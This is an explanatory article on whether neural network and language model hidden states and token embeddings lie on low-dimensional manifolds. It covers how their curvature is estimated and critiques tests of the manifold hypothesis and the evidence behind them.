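# Do Neural Network Representations Lie on Low-Dimensional Manifolds, and How Curved Are They?

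## What does it mean for a network's representations to lie on a curved manifold?

The manifold hypothesis is that data with many coordinates usually lie on or near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel photograph has a million brightness values. Almost all combinations of those values produce static, and the ones that produce a recognisable picture make up a very thin subset. Researchers first proposed the hypothesis for input data such as images and speech, and later applied it to the lists of numbers that neural networks compute from their inputs, where it is less obvious and harder to check.

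### Hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list at each stage is called a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space (the ambient space), so a collection of hidden states has a shape.

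Language models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a hidden state for each token at each layer. Most are transformers, which start from an embedding, a vector stored in a table with one entry per token, often with position information added. Each layer then adds to this vector. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes this step as the old state plus two updates: an attention update, which uses the hidden states of other tokens, and a feedforward update, which processes each token's state separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a probability for every possible next token.

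The embedding table has tens of thousands of entries. In later layers, the same word has a different hidden state in every context, so there are far more points. Findings about the table and findings about later layers therefore concern different sets of points.

### Manifolds and three kinds of dimension

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, with the same number of dimensions everywhere. A circle is a manifold because any short enough piece of it is nearly a straight segment. A figure eight is not, because the four arms that meet at its crossing never look like a single line, however much they are magnified. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best fits the manifold there. For a circle it is a line, and for the surface of a ball resting on a table, the tangent space at the point of contact is the tabletop.

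The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. One angle is enough for a circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the set, or in practice most of its variance. For a circle, it is 2. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) uses a ring to make the same contrast. The ring's intrinsic dimension stays at 1 no matter how it twists, while its linear dimension (the "embedding dimension" in that paper) depends on the twisting.

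The curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t and sin 3t is an example of a twisted ring. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the single number t fixes the point, and it closes on itself after t goes through 360 degrees, as a circle does. But its linear dimension is 6, because each coordinate carries a sixth of the variance and none can be dropped.

Real models contain curves like this. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, tracks its position in text with a fixed line width. They averaged the residual stream at the second layer for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace one twisting curve, and six straight directions capture 95% of their variance. Linear regression on the residual stream still predicts the character count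 very well (R² of 0.985), so a good linear prediction is weak evidence that a model represents a quantity along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a trade-off that explains why a curve would ripple through six dimensions to record one number. A single straight line is not expressive enough to keep the values distinct, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count would take far too many dimensions. Every point on the six-coordinate curve is the same distance from the origin, √3, or about 1.73. A circle of that radius is 10.9 units long, while the rippled curve is 23.5, so rippling gives more than twice the room to spread the values out.

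Local dimension is the intrinsic dimension measured in a small neighbourhood of one point. By definition, a manifold has the same local dimension at every point.

### Curvature and reach

Extrinsic curvature is the rate at which a set bends away from its tangent space. For a curve, it equals one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point, so tighter bends have higher curvature. Surfaces and higher-dimensional manifolds can bend by different amounts along each tangent direction and towards each perpendicular one. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, count d(p − d) principal curvatures at each point of a d-dimensional manifold in a p-dimensional space. A two-dimensional surface among hidden states with 4,096 entries would have 8,188. Any single figure for a layer's curvature summarizes many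 such numbers, and their average can be quite different from their maximum.

Intrinsic curvature is curvature that can be detected from distances measured along the surface. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares* (2010) illustrates how it differs from extrinsic curvature with a sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder. Rolling bends the sheet in the space around it but leaves every distance along the paper unchanged, so the sheet stays intrinsically flat. A sphere is intrinsically curved, which is why no flat map of the globe gets all distances right. A one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature, because it can be straightened without stretching, like a piece of string. When researchers call the character-count curve highly curved, they can only mean extrinsic curvature.

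Reach depends on both how sharply a set bends and how close it comes to touching itself. It is the largest distance within which every point off the set has a single nearest point on it. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim et al., 2017) describes it as the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely around the set. For a manifold, the reach is the smallest value, over all pairs of points p and q on it, of the squared distance between them divided by twice the distance from q to the tangent space at p. On a circle, every pair gives the radius. This matches the definition, because the centre is equally close to all points of the circle, while any point nearer to the circle has a single nearest point on it.

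Aamari and colleagues prove that only two things can set the reach: a tight bend, or a bottleneck where two separate stretches of the manifold pass near each other. A plain circle the size of the six-coordinate curve has a reach of 1.73. The curve's ripples tighten its bends to a radius of 1.41 and bring stretches about a third of the way round from each other to within 2.43 units. Half of that gap is 1.21, which is smaller than the bend radius, so the bottleneck sets the reach. Moving a stray activation back to the nearest point on the manifold requires a large reach, because an activation farther from the manifold than the reach may have two nearest points.

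### From input data to hidden states

*Representation Learning* (2012) presents the manifold hypothesis as the expectation that real-world data concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space they come in. The hypothesis was already familiar by then. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, credit it to a 2005 paper by Cayton, although methods for fitting curved surfaces to data are older. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, give examples such as speech sounds and pictures of an object under changing light, and attribute the low dimension to constraints from physical laws. They also cite a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie close to a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface.

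For synthetic images, the hypothesis is true by construction. The dSprites data set, which Koulakis and Seibold extend, contains 4,096-pixel pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart in many sizes, orientations and positions. For a given shape, the size, angle, horizontal position and vertical position determine the whole picture, so each shape gives a four-dimensional manifold. The whole data set therefore consists of three separate manifolds.

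A precise version of the hypothesis must limit how large and how sharply curved the manifold can be, because a long and winding enough curve can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman and colleagues therefore fix the dimension, a maximum volume and a minimum reach, and ask whether any manifold within those limits is close to the data on average. Without such limits, the claim that data lie near a manifold has little content, and the same is true of hidden states.

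Mabrok makes the strong claim that, at each layer, all the hidden states a language model can produce lie on one smooth, connected manifold with a dimension far below that of the ambient space. In six models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, he estimated intrinsic dimensions of 1 to 3 percent of the ambient dimension. These models are small by current standards. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't show that the states lie on a smooth manifold, because a low-dimensional set can have corners and crossings. A figure eight, for example, is one-dimensional but crosses itself.

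The claim about hidden states also does not simply follow from the one about inputs. For images, the two are at least connected, because turning an object gradually gives a continuous family of pictures, and the layers of ordinary networks cannot raise the dimension of that family, though they can crease it or fold it across itself. Text has no such continuous family of inputs, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". If the hidden states of a language model do fill only a low-dimensional smooth set, the reason must be the regularities of language and what training does with them.

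In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) rejected the hypothesis for the token embeddings of all four language models they tested, mainly because the local dimension varies from token to token. Later work makes narrower claims. Mabrok gives empirical evidence for a manifold in the layers after the embedding, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a manifold only within each small neighbourhood of related meanings.

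Another response is to allow a broader class of shapes. A stratified space, as *Towards Stratified Space Learning* (2021) describes it, consists of manifold pieces of any dimension glued together. In a balloon on a string, for example, the two-dimensional rubber meets the one-dimensional string at the knot. An average dimension of 1.5 would describe neither part. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) finds clusters of different local dimension in the first transformer block of a network trained on a memory game, and objects to averaging for the same reason.

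Much of the theory of manifolds assumes smoothness and positive reach, but *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) points out that both commonly fail in the wider class of stratified spaces. The balloon and its string, for example, have zero reach, because some points in the corner between string and rubber have two nearest neighbours, one on each, and such points exist arbitrarily close to the knot.

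### Four things that go by the name "manifold"

Researchers often use the word "manifold" loosely, to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure that representations appear to lie on. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, note that the "neural manifolds" of neuroscience are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense, because of noise and sparse sampling.

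The loose use of "manifold" matters more because researchers apply the word to different sets of points. Mabrok's hypothesis concerns the activation cloud, the set of all hidden states a model produces at one layer over a large body of inputs. Work on object recognition usually concerns class manifolds. In an example from Chung and Abbott, the class manifold of dogs covers every breed, size and viewing angle. A feature manifold is the curve or surface along which a network represents the values of one concept, such as the character count. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots feature manifolds for colours, years and dates. A trajectory is the ordered series of hidden states at one layer for successive video frames or tokens.

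The idea of feature manifolds grew out of the simpler linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction and that a hidden state is a sum of a few such directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular arrangements of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which contradict the strong form but not the weak one.

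Bhalla and colleagues generalise the sum of directions to a sum of manifolds, in which a hidden state is the sum of one point from each of the few feature manifolds present in the input. They offer this as a model to reason with and do not claim that networks obey it. In this model, individual features can be manifolds even when the activation cloud is not. Suppose that weekdays and months lie on two perfect circles in perpendicular planes. Tokens that involve both then fill a two-dimensional torus, while tokens that involve only a weekday stay on a one-dimensional circle, so the cloud has no single dimension. Under this model, the negative result of Robinson and colleagues is not evidence against circular weekdays, nor does finding such circles support a smooth cloud.

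In the other pairs, too, one property doesn't determine the other. If a network mapped each of 1,000 categories to a single point, every class manifold would have dimension zero, but the 1,000 points could still span 999 linear dimensions. A trajectory on a curved surface can be straight if it runs along the length of a rolled-up sheet, for example, and a jagged trajectory can lie in a flat plane.

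## How is curvature measured from a sample of activations?

Curvature is a property of a smooth curve or surface, but an experiment yields only a finite number of hidden states, so researchers have to infer the curvature from how neighbouring points are arranged. The overall spread of the points is not enough, because two data sets can have the same covariance and lie on manifolds of very different curvature, as *Shape Operator PCA* (2026) points out. For example, points on a circle can have the same variance in every direction as points scattered evenly over a larger, flat disc.

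Most estimators start by finding the tangent space at a point, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. If the manifold has dimension d, the top d directions for the points in a small neighbourhood approximate its tangent space there.

### Variance outside the tangent plane

The simplest estimator uses PCA to fit a plane of a chosen dimension d to a hidden state and its nearest neighbours, then computes the share of the neighbours' variance that lies outside the plane. This share is zero for a flat sheet and positive for a curved one, because a curved sheet bends away from the plane near the edge of the neighbourhood.

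The ratio of variance off the tangent to variance along it depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as the curvature. An arc of a circle of radius R, with points spread evenly over a length r to either side of its midpoint, shows this. Positions along the tangent at the midpoint have a variance of about r²/3. A point at distance s from the midpoint lies about s²/(2R) off the tangent, and these offsets have a variance of about r⁴/(45R²). The ratio is therefore about r²/(15R²), which is 0.07% at r = 0.1R and about 7% at r = R. Making the neighbourhood ten times wider increases the ratio a hundredfold, even though the circle's curvature is 1/R everywhere.

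Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001R in each of 4,096 coordinates adds a total variance of 0.0041R², while the variance along the arc at r = 0.1R is only 0.0033R². About 55% of the total variance then lies off the tangent. A researcher who attributed all of that 55% to bending would infer a radius about 43 times too small. A wider neighbourhood helps, because the noise does not grow with r. But the variance from bending exceeds the noise variance only once the arc covers about a fifth of the circle, and by then the direction of the arc at its ends differs by 38 degrees from the tangent at its midpoint.

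Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, analysed this trade-off for manifolds of any dimension. On a noisy surface in three dimensions, small neighbourhoods gave randomly oriented tangent planes, and large ones gave planes tilted by the curvature. Adapting the radius to the local noise and curvature corrected the planes almost everywhere except in a small, very sharply bent region. They also derived a limit on how much noise and curvature can occur together. Roughly, the manifold must bend less sharply than the ball that the noise forms around each point. In the arc example this ball has a radius of 0.064R, so PCA can still find the tangent if there are enough points. The off-tangent variance is still useless, because it adds up the noise from thousands of perpendicular directions.

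One remedy is to compare two neighbourhood sizes. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) computed the off-plane share for 30 and for 200 neighbours in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took the increase from the smaller neighbourhood to the larger as curvature, and counted any decrease as zero. This method can miss real curvature. In the noisy arc, the off-tangent share falls from 55% at r = 0.1R to 24% at r = 0.2R, so the arc would count as flat.

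The method may also indicate bends that aren't there. The layers that Zaher and colleagues examined most closely have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26. In a 20-dimensional set, 200 neighbours reach only about 10% farther than 30 do, so a true bend would raise the off-plane share by only about a fifth. But 30 neighbours span at most 30 directions, so a 20-dimensional plane captures at least two-thirds of their variance whatever their shape. With 200 neighbours, it may capture as little as a tenth. Some of the measured increase in the off-plane share could therefore come from the larger number of neighbours rather than from curvature.

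The choice of d also matters. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) defines "local curvature" as the share of variance outside the top direction. By that definition, a flat 20-dimensional patch with equal variance in all 20 directions has a curvature of 0.95.

### Rotation of the tangent plane

A second estimator fits planes at two neighbouring points and measures the angles between them. Zaher and colleagues fitted each plane to 50 neighbours, compared each point's plane with those of its five nearest neighbours, and averaged the squared sines of the angles. The result is 0 if the planes coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. On the noise-free arc, tangents at points 0.1R apart differ by 5.7 degrees, so the squared sine is 0.01. That is 15 times the off-tangent share at r = 0.1R, so the angle between planes is the more sensitive measure of gentle bends.

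The estimator is also sensitive to errors in the planes. Two planes fitted to noisy points on a flat sheet will differ slightly, and the estimator counts the difference as rotation. The opposite error occurs because neighbouring points share many of their own neighbours, which makes the two planes look more alike than they should. This version also does not divide by the distance between the points, so a denser sample of the same surface gives a lower result. For ordered states, such as those for successive video frames, researchers can skip the planes and measure the angle between successive steps.

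### A fitted quadratic

The two estimators above each give one number per point, while a more detailed one fits a curved surface to the point's neighbourhood. Kaslovsky and Meyer model this surface by its height above the tangent plane. In each perpendicular direction, the height is half the sum of the squared tangent coordinates, each multiplied by a principal curvature. A general fit also includes products of different coordinates, because the surface may bend along different axes towards different perpendicular directions. Together the coefficients make up the second fundamental form, the standard description of extrinsic curvature. *Shape Operator PCA* approximates this form with the squares and products of local PCA coordinates.

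Fitting a quadratic is difficult because it has so many coefficients. On a 20-dimensional surface, there are 210 squares and products of the coordinates, so the fit needs well over 200 neighbours, all close enough for a quadratic to approximate the surface. In a model with 2,048-dimensional hidden states, the fit has to estimate 210 coefficients for each of the 2,028 directions perpendicular to the surface, or about 426,000 per point.

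*Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) computes mean curvature in local PCA coordinates. Mean curvature loses information because it averages the principal curvatures. For example, a saddle that bends up along one axis and equally far down along the other has a mean curvature of zero, even though it is curved.

These methods have often proved unreliable. Spang (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Surface Curvature Information from Point Cloud Data*, surveyed such estimators in fewer than 10 dimensions and found that it is often hard to recover a robust manifold structure even in simple cases. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls curvature estimates on sparse, high-dimensional point clouds "extremely noisy and unreliable". It generates near-copies of each image to fill in the neighbourhood, but text cannot be varied as finely.

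### Path length against straight-line distance

Another approach divides the distance between two points along the surface by the straight-line distance between them. This ratio is 1 on a flat sheet without holes and 1.57 for opposite ends of a semicircle. For a short arc of length s on a circle of radius R, it is about 1 + s²/(24R²), so the ratio detects large bends much better than small ones. To estimate the distance along the surface, researchers link each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and find the shortest route through the links.

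A single wrong link can ruin the estimate. If two separate stretches of the surface pass close to each other, a link across the gap creates a shortcut that hides the bend. Noise has the opposite effect, because it makes the route zigzag, which lengthens it and exaggerates the bend. Over ten steps of 0.02R along the noisy arc, the true ratio of route length to straight-line distance is 1.002, but noise in 4,096 coordinates makes each step about 0.093R long and raises the ratio to 4.2.

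### Curvature from a smooth map

If a formula for the surface is available, calculus gives its curvature exactly. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each point to a few coordinates and rebuilds it from them, can provide such a formula. Its decoder, which rebuilds the point, is a smooth map from the coordinates to a surface. In *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models*, Lee and Park (2023) use the decoder's derivatives to find the tangent space and then measure how fast it turns. For a circle of radius R, their measure equals 1/R². The method does not require choosing a neighbourhood size.

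The computed curvature is exact only for the fitted surface. Lee (*A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders*, 2023) stresses that the sampled points alone do not determine that surface. Lee and Park trained autoencoders on 200 points from a smooth bowl, and the more noise they added, the more curved the learned surface was.

When a feature's values are known, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers can get a better estimate by averaging many hidden states for each value and fitting a spline (a smooth curve in polynomial pieces) through the averages. Averaging 100 states cuts the variance of independent noise by a factor of 100. The remaining error still matters because curvature depends on second derivatives. On a circle of radius R, a ripple with amplitude 0.001R and wavelength 0.1R would be invisible on most plots, but its peak curvature would be about four times the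 circle's.

A trained network is a smooth map, so its derivatives can carry tangent planes from one layer to the next. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, estimated tangent planes among the token embeddings and carried them to later layers this way. They tested the method on a small network that adds numbers modulo 53 and copies a list of eight numbers. The addition uses two circles and the copying uses flat pieces, so they knew the correct tangent planes. The carried planes matched these almost perfectly. PCA on neighbouring hidden states did worse because some neighbours belonged to other pieces of the stratified space.

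In a real language model, the correct plane is unknown. In OLMo-2 7B, the local PCA plane contained about 98% of the squared length of the hidden state, but it overlapped with the carried-forward plane hardly more than a random plane would. Mackey and colleagues doubt that the 98% reflects real geometry, and they suspect that their own carried-forward planes are poor for this model too. Any curvature estimate based on either set of planes is therefore also doubtful.

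### Near-zero residuals in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia

Mabrok measured curvature in the same six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families whose intrinsic dimension he estimated. He ran them on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer. The share of variance outside the local PCA plane was around 0.00001 at every layer. He takes this as evidence that the hidden states lie on a smooth manifold, which its tangent planes approximate well.

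By the arc formula, a share of 0.00001 means that the neighbourhood extends only 1.2% of the radius of curvature to either side. That would be unremarkable for a tiny neighbourhood, but 1,800 points are too few for neighbourhoods to be tiny in 20 dimensions, roughly the peak intrinsic dimension he reports. If the points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 20 nearest its centre would reach about 80% of the way to the edge. Taken at face value, the result implies that the activation cloud is almost flat across most of its width. About 20 straight directions would then hold nearly all of a layer's variance, which an ordinary PCA of the whole layer could check.

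The plane may also fit well because there are too few neighbours for its dimension. Twenty neighbours, for example, span at most 19 directions around their mean, so a plane with nearly that many dimensions leaves almost nothing outside it, whatever the shape of the set. The paper gives neither the number of neighbours nor the number of directions kept, so we can't tell how much this contributed. A few states of extreme length could also dominate the variance and make everything else look negligible. Zaher and colleagues drop the longest and shortest 5% of states for this reason, though doing so hardly changed the curvature profiles in Gemma 2.

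Mabrok also estimated how much the tangent plane rotates and described the rotation as bounded across layers. That adds little, since angles between planes are always bounded. The measurements are compatible with a nearly flat cloud but do not prove that the cloud is nearly flat. A useful control would run the same code on 1,800 points from a flat sheet and 1,800 from a sphere, with matching dimensions and noise. If both gave 0.00001, the figure would carry no information about curvature.

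In Gemma 2, by contrast, Zaher and colleagues used 50,000 states per layer and found that both of their curvature measures rose through the early layers and then levelled off. The two measures have a correlation of 0.98, but they use the same neighbour graph and the same kind of local PCA, so neither independently confirms the other. Zaher and colleagues also found that the measures predict how the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders varies between layers, so the measures do reflect a real property of the layers, though not necessarily curvature alone.

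### The choice of metric

All the results so far use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of numbers, and curvature depends on that choice. If a layer doubles the length of every hidden state, all extrinsic curvatures halve. If it stretches a circle of radius R to twice its width in one direction, the curvature of the resulting ellipse ranges from 1/(4R) to 2/R. The next layer's weights could undo either change, so neither has to affect what the model computes.

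Mabrok instead measures distance by the effect on the model's output, using the Fisher information metric. Under this metric, two hidden states are close if they give similar probabilities for the next token. At the last layer, the metric is the matrix G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the list of token probabilities and W is the final matrix that turns a hidden state into token scores. For a small change δ in the hidden state, ½δᵀGδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the old and new probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, the same small change in the gap between their scores produces about five times as much distance when the tokens are equally likely as when one has a probability of 99%.

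Measuring distance with the Fisher metric on the output distribution can turn a flat surface into a curved one. For example, a plane of hidden states that covers every possible split of probability among three tokens has zero Euclidean curvature. But Zaher and colleagues note that probability distributions under the Fisher metric form part of a sphere of radius 2. For three tokens, the plane becomes an eighth of that sphere, which is intrinsically curved. Its intrinsic dimension stays the same, as a manifold's does whenever every direction along it has some effect on the output.

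Mabrok's theory uses the Fisher metric, but his curvature measurements come from PCA with Euclidean distance. GPT-2's hidden states could be flat in the Euclidean sense and still be strongly curved in the Fisher metric. Zaher and colleagues also measured only Euclidean curvature, which suits their purpose because sparse autoencoders learn by reducing Euclidean error. Before the last layer, the Fisher metric also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the derivatives of all remaining layers at every hidden state.

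The Fisher metric G shrinks towards zero where the model is nearly certain of the next token, so hidden states that differ in meaning end up almost no distance apart. Mabrok suggests adding a small multiple of the Euclidean metric to prevent this, but the curvature then depends on the multiple chosen.

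## Does the whole set of embeddings or hidden states pass a test for being a manifold?

Fefferman and colleagues turned their version of the manifold hypothesis, which limits the manifold's dimension (d), volume (V) and reach (τ), into a statistical test. Given a random sample and an allowed mean squared distance ε between the data and the manifold, the test returns one of two answers: some manifold fits the data within looser limits (volume CV, reach τ/C and error Cε), or no manifold fits within stricter ones (V/C, Cτ and ε/C). The constant C depends only on d. For data in between, both answers can be true.

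The number of points required grows steeply with d but does not depend on the number of coordinates. For a ten-dimensional manifold of volume 1 and reach 0.1 inside a ball of radius 1, with an ε of 0.01, the formula without its unknown constants gives about 10²⁵ points. The bound on computing time grows exponentially with the number of points. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real data might need far fewer points. But Fefferman and colleagues do not give values for the key constants, so Robinson and colleagues consider the test impossible to use in practice.

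Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, offer a rougher test that can be run in practice. It sorts the points by local dimension, fits flat pieces to each group and checks whether the points lie farther from the pieces than expected. They tried it on a sphere with a line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, both with only three coordinates per point.

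### Image classes as separate manifolds

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. To look for gaps between classes, they used image generators that turn random noise into pictures through a continuous function. Such a generator cannot produce two separate sets of images without also producing some in between, so they compared one generator for a whole data set with a separate generator for each class, using the same total amount of computation.

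With one type of generator, using a separate version for each class lowered a standard image-quality score (lower is better) from 19.1 to 13.5 on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 51.2 to 36.8 on pictures of clothing, and from 146.7 to 133.3 on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Dividing the images at random made all three scores worse, so the gain did not come just from having more generators. But on house numbers (SVHN), the random split did slightly better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse than a single generator, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

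These gains are only indirect evidence of gaps, because a generator that has to learn a single class also has an easier task. Gaps alone would not contradict the manifold hypothesis either, since separate pieces of equal dimension still form a manifold. Brown and colleagues found stronger evidence against it when they estimated the dimension of each class separately and got a wide range in every data set except SVHN. This is plausible, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. But they made these estimates from pixels, and a network may change the dimension of a class as it processes the images.

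### Counting neighbours

If points fill a d-dimensional set evenly, the number within distance r of any one of them is proportional to rᵈ. Doubling r doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a plane. A plot of log count against log r is then a straight line with slope d. Robinson and colleagues drew this plot for every token in the embedding tables of four language models. The slope for the token "#" in GPT-2 is about 53.

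On a manifold without edges, the slope should stay constant as r grows, at least while r is well below the reach. The test therefore rejects the manifold hypothesis for a token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

A second test allows for noise, which can add dimensions at small scales. Its null hypothesis is that the tokens lie on a fiber bundle, a space made by attaching a copy of the same fiber to every point of a lower-dimensional base. Formally, a smooth map takes the whole space onto the base, and its matrix of derivatives has rank equal to the base's dimension everywhere. A long strip of paper two centimetres wide is a fiber bundle whose base is the length and whose fiber is the width. Around a point on its midline, the number of points within distance r grows as r² up to one centimetre and roughly as r well beyond that, so the slope on a log-log plot falls from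 2 towards 1.

Robinson and colleagues argue that on any fiber bundle the slope cannot increase as r grows, so a significant increase rejects both hypotheses. In the example of the balloon on a string, the slope around a point on the string is 1 until the ball of radius r reaches the rubber, and then it rises.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections | Dimension at small radii | Dimension at larger radii |
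|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | over 1,000,000 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 135 | 2 |

The tests reject the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in every model, and the fiber bundle hypothesis at some tokens in every model except Pythia. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but different tokens fail in each, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on the vocabulary.

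### How strong are the rejections?

The 195 manifold rejections make up only 0.12% of the tokens. A single rejection can refute a claim about the whole set, but only if it is not a false alarm. Without a correction for the number of tokens, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 rejections by chance in each of GPT-2 and Pythia and about 32 in each of Llemma and Mistral, and the actual numbers are not much higher.

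Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers the number of tokens, almost none of the rejections are due to chance. Otherwise, most of them could be false alarms, though probably not all, because 48 tokens across the four models have p-values below 0.0001, about three times as many as chance would give. The smallest p-value in each model also stays below 0.01 when multiplied by the number of tokens.

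Their other evidence is that the slopes vary widely from token to token. In an earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) found a median local dimension of 16 for GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the rest. They concluded from this variation, and from visible corners in the curves, that the tokens lie on a stratified space. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used a different measure and also found a range of dimensions. Tokens with low dimension often had neighbours with related meanings, unlike tokens with high dimension.

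The highest of these dimension estimates are hard to take literally. At a slope of 498, the count rises from 10 tokens to 50,000 while the radius grows by only 1.7%. Nearly the whole vocabulary would then be at almost the same distance, so the neighbourhood would not be local. Llemma's estimate of over a million is impossible in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) plots one of Llemma's curves, for a closing brace, which is almost vertical at a distance of about 1.2. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly equidistant, so a steep slope may reflect a lack of structure. The estimates also change with the range of radii used.

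### Curvature, density and a finite vocabulary

A change in slope can come from a singularity, a point where the set stops looking like flat space, but Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that strong curvature can also cause one. They chose the reach by inspection, and if the true reach is smaller, a ball can take in a second stretch of the same manifold, which can also change the slope.

The six-coordinate curve from the first section shows how large this effect can be. The curve is smooth and has dimension 1 everywhere, but separate stretches of it come within 2.43 units of each other. If points are spread evenly along it, a ball of radius 2.43 around any point contains 25% of them, and a ball of radius 2.50 contains 41%. The slope between these radii is about 17. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis of a manifold with a reach above 2.5, but the curve has no singularity.

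Uneven density has a similar effect. The derivation assumes that the tokens sample the space evenly, but nothing in training ensures this. Suppose that tokens lie on a straight line and that, measured from one of them, the density is ten times higher beyond a distance of 1 than within it. Increasing the radius from 1 to 1.1 then doubles the count, which gives a slope of about 7 even though the manifold is flat. The strongly negative intrinsic curvature that Robinson, Dey and Sweet report may also partly reflect density. They infer it from an upward bend in the curve, and a density that increases away from the token also bends the curve upwards.

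The embedding table is also a finite list, with no further tokens to sample, so asking whether it is a manifold means asking whether an evenly filled, gently curved manifold would be a good model of it. The four tables fit that model poorly, but this result does not carry over to the hidden states of later layers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares token embeddings with hidden states in a language model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Its dimension estimate for the embedding table is well below that for random vectors and also differs from the dimensions of the hidden-state trajectories.

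### Words with several meanings

Tokens may be singular because they have several meanings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, proposed that word vectors lie on a pinched manifold, a manifold with some of its points glued together. If each meaning has its own point on a smooth surface, then giving a word like "bank" a single vector glues two distant points together. The neighbourhood of that vector then consists of two patches that touch at a single point. Their topological measure of this pinching correlated well with the number of meanings a word has.

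Some tokens that failed Robinson and colleagues' fiber bundle test fit this explanation. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But "Malaysian", "Palestinian" and "Thankfully" also failed, and they fit less obviously. Many common English words have several meanings, so a few examples are weak evidence without a comparison with the tokens that passed. Robinson and colleagues also argue that violations at larger radii fit this explanation and are more common than those at small radii. In GPT-2, however, 12 of the 19 violations are at small radii.

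The slope test is not well suited to finding pinches. If two flat sheets touch at one point, a ball of any small radius around that point contains twice as many tokens as it would on a single sheet, so the slope stays at 2. The slope changes only for tokens near the pinch, when their balls grow large enough to reach the second sheet. If ambiguous words sit at pinches, the test should therefore flag their neighbours more readily than the words themselves.

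### Can context remove a singularity?

Robinson and colleagues argue that longer prompts cannot persistently remove the singularities, even though readers can usually tell from context which meaning of "bank" applies. They consider T, the set of single token embeddings, and Tʷ, the set of all sequences of w token embeddings. Their Lemma 1 states that if X and the product X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold too. If T is not a manifold, it would follow that Tʷ⁻¹ and Tʷ cannot both be manifolds, so at least every other prompt length has singularities.

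The lemma is false for topological spaces in general. R. H. Bing's "dogbone space" is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The published proof treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a smooth map with derivatives of full rank. This assumes that Y has a smooth structure, which is what the proof needs to show.

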